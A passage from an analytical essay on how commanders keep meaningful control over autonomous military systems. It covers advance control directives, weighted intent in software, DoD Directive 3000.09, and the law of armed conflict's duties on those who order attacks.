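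On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. It reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the report when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues think a good human subordinate would have done the same, and they are probably right, since waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier. But the commander's approval came too late to have prevented harm if the first part of the detour had led through a minefield. His order was also vague. It required the vehicle to notify him but didn't specify whether it should wait for a reply, or whether two detours of 4 per cent each would break the limit. A commander who means a limit to be firm has to say what the vehicle should do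 when it can't reach him.

The story can illustrate the principles but can't show that machines meet them, because its writers decided that the vehicle would interpret the intent correctly. The rating for shared understanding is especially doubtful. Hepworth and colleagues themselves report that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has defined or measured the machine's understanding. Bunker's "yes and no" seems closer to the evidence.

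Both assessments also seem to give the vehicle too much credit for dealing with risk. It can calculate a 15 per cent chance of detection, but it has nothing to lose, whereas the unconscious soldier bears the risk that the commander accepts.

Hepworth and colleagues accept a one-way form of trust, in which the commander can rely on a machine that has proved itself within known limits, but the machine doesn't trust him back. They warn that soldiers may read too much into the machine's behaviour. For example, a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant might seem fond of him, when a quirk in its reward has led it to prefer a familiar radio beacon. They also cite Lushenko and Sparrow, who found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans direct the robots than in one where a machine gives the directions.

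Critics of autonomous weapons often fear an "accountability gap", in which nobody answers for what the machine does. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the machine's use, and they would hold people accountable through the controls of the whole military unit. But a long chain can leave each person with a small share of the blame. Annett and Giordano list this diffusion of responsibility as the main operational risk at their fourth level, where a system selects and carries out its own actions within a defined set of missions. Armed forces could reduce this risk by having named people sign for particular parts, such as the test results, the limits and the order to begin.

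### Advance control directives

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) had used the same phrase three years earlier for a different idea. It concerns situations in which a person can't usefully decide at the time, such as when there are too many machines to follow, a machine reacts too fast, or so little happens for weeks that nobody can keep paying attention.

Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would similarly record, before deployment, what an autonomous system may do.

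The people who will authorise the system's actions first have to learn how it behaves, through development, simulations, exercises, trials and use in the field. Devitt suggests changing the speed of the simulations, slowing down responses to cyberattacks so that people can think about each decision, and speeding up long undersea patrols to keep them alert. The authorisers then consult experts and specify which actions they authorise. After an incident, investigators can compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

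Suppose the depot has a jammer that can bring down small drones, and the staff have two seconds to react to each one. They watch 200 simulated attacks at a tenth of normal speed. In one of them, the jammer brings down a friendly drone whose identification signal has failed. The staff then agree on a rule they could not have worked out in two seconds during a real attack. Friendly drones must return along a particular corridor, and the jammer may not act there without a person's approval.

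The preparation matters because, under Devitt's conditions, a person is morally responsible for a decision only if they make it freely, are capable of making it, know enough about it and can foresee its consequences reasonably well. An officer who signs a directive for a system he has never seen in action would fail at least the last two conditions.

A directive can cover only what its writers foresee, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns. The comparison with a patient's medical directive is limited because a doctor reading it at the bedside may notice that it doesn't fit the case, while an autonomous weapon would have to apply its directive without that check. A weapon's directive also endangers people who haven't agreed to it, whereas patients accept risks to their own bodies.

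Devitt answers that people can't speed up careful thought, so in a very fast operation the alternative to deciding in advance is often a rushed decision or none. A written directive also gives investigators something definite to check. These arguments are convincing for the jammer, which does one job in one place, but less so for an open-ended objective, because a directive that lists the permitted actions for each situation starts to turn command by intent back into command by plan.

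### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano want to put the commander's preferences into the software. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that human approval of a strike comes too late. By then, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the human can only accept or reject what is left. Asking for approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

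They would therefore translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights before the operation, along with rules for adjusting them as conditions change. They describe the software's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how often a kind of behaviour changes. The objective and the policy limits change slowly, so they have a low frequency. Reactions to local events have a high one. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly each kind of behaviour comes through, and the result, S(f), is what the system actually does. In its simplest form, this would be:

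S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

Suppose a patrol vehicle would by default move 100 metres off its line to investigate each noise. A commander who wants it to stay near the fence could set the weight for such reactions at 0.3, so that it moves only 30 metres. After a report of intruders, the commander could raise the weight to 0.8, and the vehicle would move 80 metres. The weight on watching the fence would stay at 1 all night.

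But a weight only makes a reaction weaker or stronger, and some actions need to be forbidden. If the village begins 20 metres from the patrol line, a vehicle that moves 30 metres still enters it. The proposal includes constraints that could prevent this, but the spectrum doesn't show how they would work. The notation is also inconsistent, since the main text defines S(f) as the system's behaviour and the diagram's caption defines it as supervisory constraints. At this stage the formula is more an analogy with signal processing than a method a programmer could follow.

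A deeper problem with deciding early is that the commander doesn't yet have the facts. A weight on civilian harm can't reflect the school bus that turns into the road an hour later unless the software recognises the bus and correctly judges what it means for the attack. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, had themselves argued that only human reasoning can assess whether an attack is proportionate. In that version of the proposal, a human had to evaluate and approve target designation and engagement immediately. They accepted that this would cause some delay but argued that the delay allows more accurate judgment.

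*Losing the Loop*, published shortly before the Breaking Defense article, still called for mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds and logs that investigators could audit. The Breaking Defense article instead moves authority from real-time decisions to the design of the system. The two positions are compatible if the weights set in advance supplement a human decision to attack. The weights would then stop the software from closing off good options, and a person would still look at the target. If the weights replace that decision, the 2025 argument still needs an answer.

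The 2025 version also divides oversight among system architects, who write the basic logic; commanders, who set the mission's limits; and supervisors in the field, who can override the system. This could leave a commander answering for a default weight that an architect chose years before. The commander should at least see the weights and sign for them, since changing one can send the patrol through the woods.

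### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original text on 25 January 2023, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave this as the most recent update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered a new directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing about what the definitions needed in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No replacement seems to have been published, so the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules in force.

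Under the Pentagon's guidance, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of a missile that locks on to its target after launch.

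Designers must build the weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The military must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and, with some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The directive also requires anyone who authorises or directs the use of these weapons, or operates them, to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

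None of this requires a human to approve each target. When the 2023 version was released, Breaking Defense quoted a description of the directive as not prohibiting any particular weapon system. A commander can therefore exercise judgment before activation, when he decides where and for how long to use the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, objects that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who decides. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* finds the same gap in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment but doesn't define that judgment.

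The bill's mention of planning matters because the Department of Defense's directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover the depot's unarmed patrol or most of the planning software CERDEC wrote about. Yet a program that ranks targets may have more influence on who dies than the missile's guidance system does. CSIS proposes treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

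### What the law asks of the person who orders an attack

The law of armed conflict puts its duties on people and states, whatever weapon they use. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, sets out the rules for attacks most fully. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

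Commanders can also be criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule is hard to apply to software because a machine can't commit a crime. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon answers mainly for their own decision to use it, including where and with what limits.

War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. If a careful commander's weapon hits a bus because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, he may have committed no crime. This partly resolves the dispute about the accountability gap. Hepworth and colleagues are right that somebody always decided to use the machine, but that doesn't mean somebody is always guilty. The same is true of a bomb with a faulty fin, but unforeseen results may be more common with software that chooses its own targets.

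### What the commander can know, foresee and stop

Suppose a commander wants to stop ammunition from reaching an enemy position across a river. Under command by directive, a pilot uses video to fly an armed drone to a lorry. Under command by plan, the staff pick out a parked lorry and set a time, and the software flies there and attacks. Under command by intent, the software is ordered to stop ammunition lorries on the road until dawn, and it finds and attacks them. The last row of the table applies the directive's definitions to these examples.

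| | Command by directive | Command by plan | Command by intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human knows | What the camera shows at that moment | The lorry and its surroundings when the staff made the plan | The objective, the area, the limits and the test results |
| What the human can foresee | The next few seconds | The attack, if nothing changes | The kind of target and perhaps an error rate, but not which vehicle or when |
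| What the human can stop | The attack, until shortly before impact, while the link works | The attack, if someone is watching and the link works | The mission, while the link works; a single attack only with enough warning |
| Class under the 2023 directive | Not autonomous, because a human selects the target | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, because the software selects the lorries |

The pilot is best placed to fulfil the duty to call off an attack, and the commander who sent him may know much less. Under command by plan, the information can go out of date. If an ambulance parks beside the lorry 20 minutes after the staff choose it as a target, the attack may have become unlawful, but nobody will know unless someone is watching the lorry.

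Under command by intent, the commander has to take most of his precautions beforehand, by limiting the area, the time and the kinds of target. Suppose six civilian vehicles an hour use the road at night, and the software mistakes one in 200 for an ammunition lorry. If the errors are independent, a one-hour mission has about a 3 per cent chance of attacking at least one civilian vehicle, and an eight-hour mission has about a 21 per cent chance. The commander can foresee this risk and has to decide whether to accept it, even though he can't know which vehicle the software will misidentify. However, the error rate comes from tests, and the true rate may be far higher on a night when families are fleeing in farm lorries.

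A weapon commanded by intent isn't always autonomous in the directive's sense, because the definition depends on who selects the target. The drone could plan its own search, timing and route, then show each lorry to an operator, who would decide whether to attack. This would also keep CERDEC's promise about final decisions, at least for the most important one.

### Whether an objective gives enough control

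The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants more control than an objective and some limits provide. In its 2021 position, which Devitt cites, it calls for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people. It argues that users have difficulty anticipating and limiting the effects of such weapons. The order to stop lorries until dawn would fail to meet the requirement for supervision and timely intervention as soon as a jammer cut the link.

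Hepworth and colleagues think that a requirement for constant oversight gives the enemy something to attack. In their view, a commander keeps enough authority by setting the purpose and limits of a machine that others have tested and certified. Supporters can add that armies have long used weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells. But a shell lands soon after it is fired, close to where the gunner aimed, while a drone that hunts lorries all night can choose a target hours after the commander's decision.

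How much can change in those hours seems a better test than whether the order stated an objective or listed tasks. Very little changes around a jammer at a fence in two seconds. The evacuation vehicle had longer and met an unexpected tree, but it was unarmed and its detour mostly affected the soldier it was meant to save. On the road, one civilian lorry can change whether an attack is lawful, so an objective with limits is not enough there unless the commander has good reason to think civilians will stay away. Having an operator confirm each attack would solve much of the problem, but the drone would have to let ammunition through whenever the link failed.
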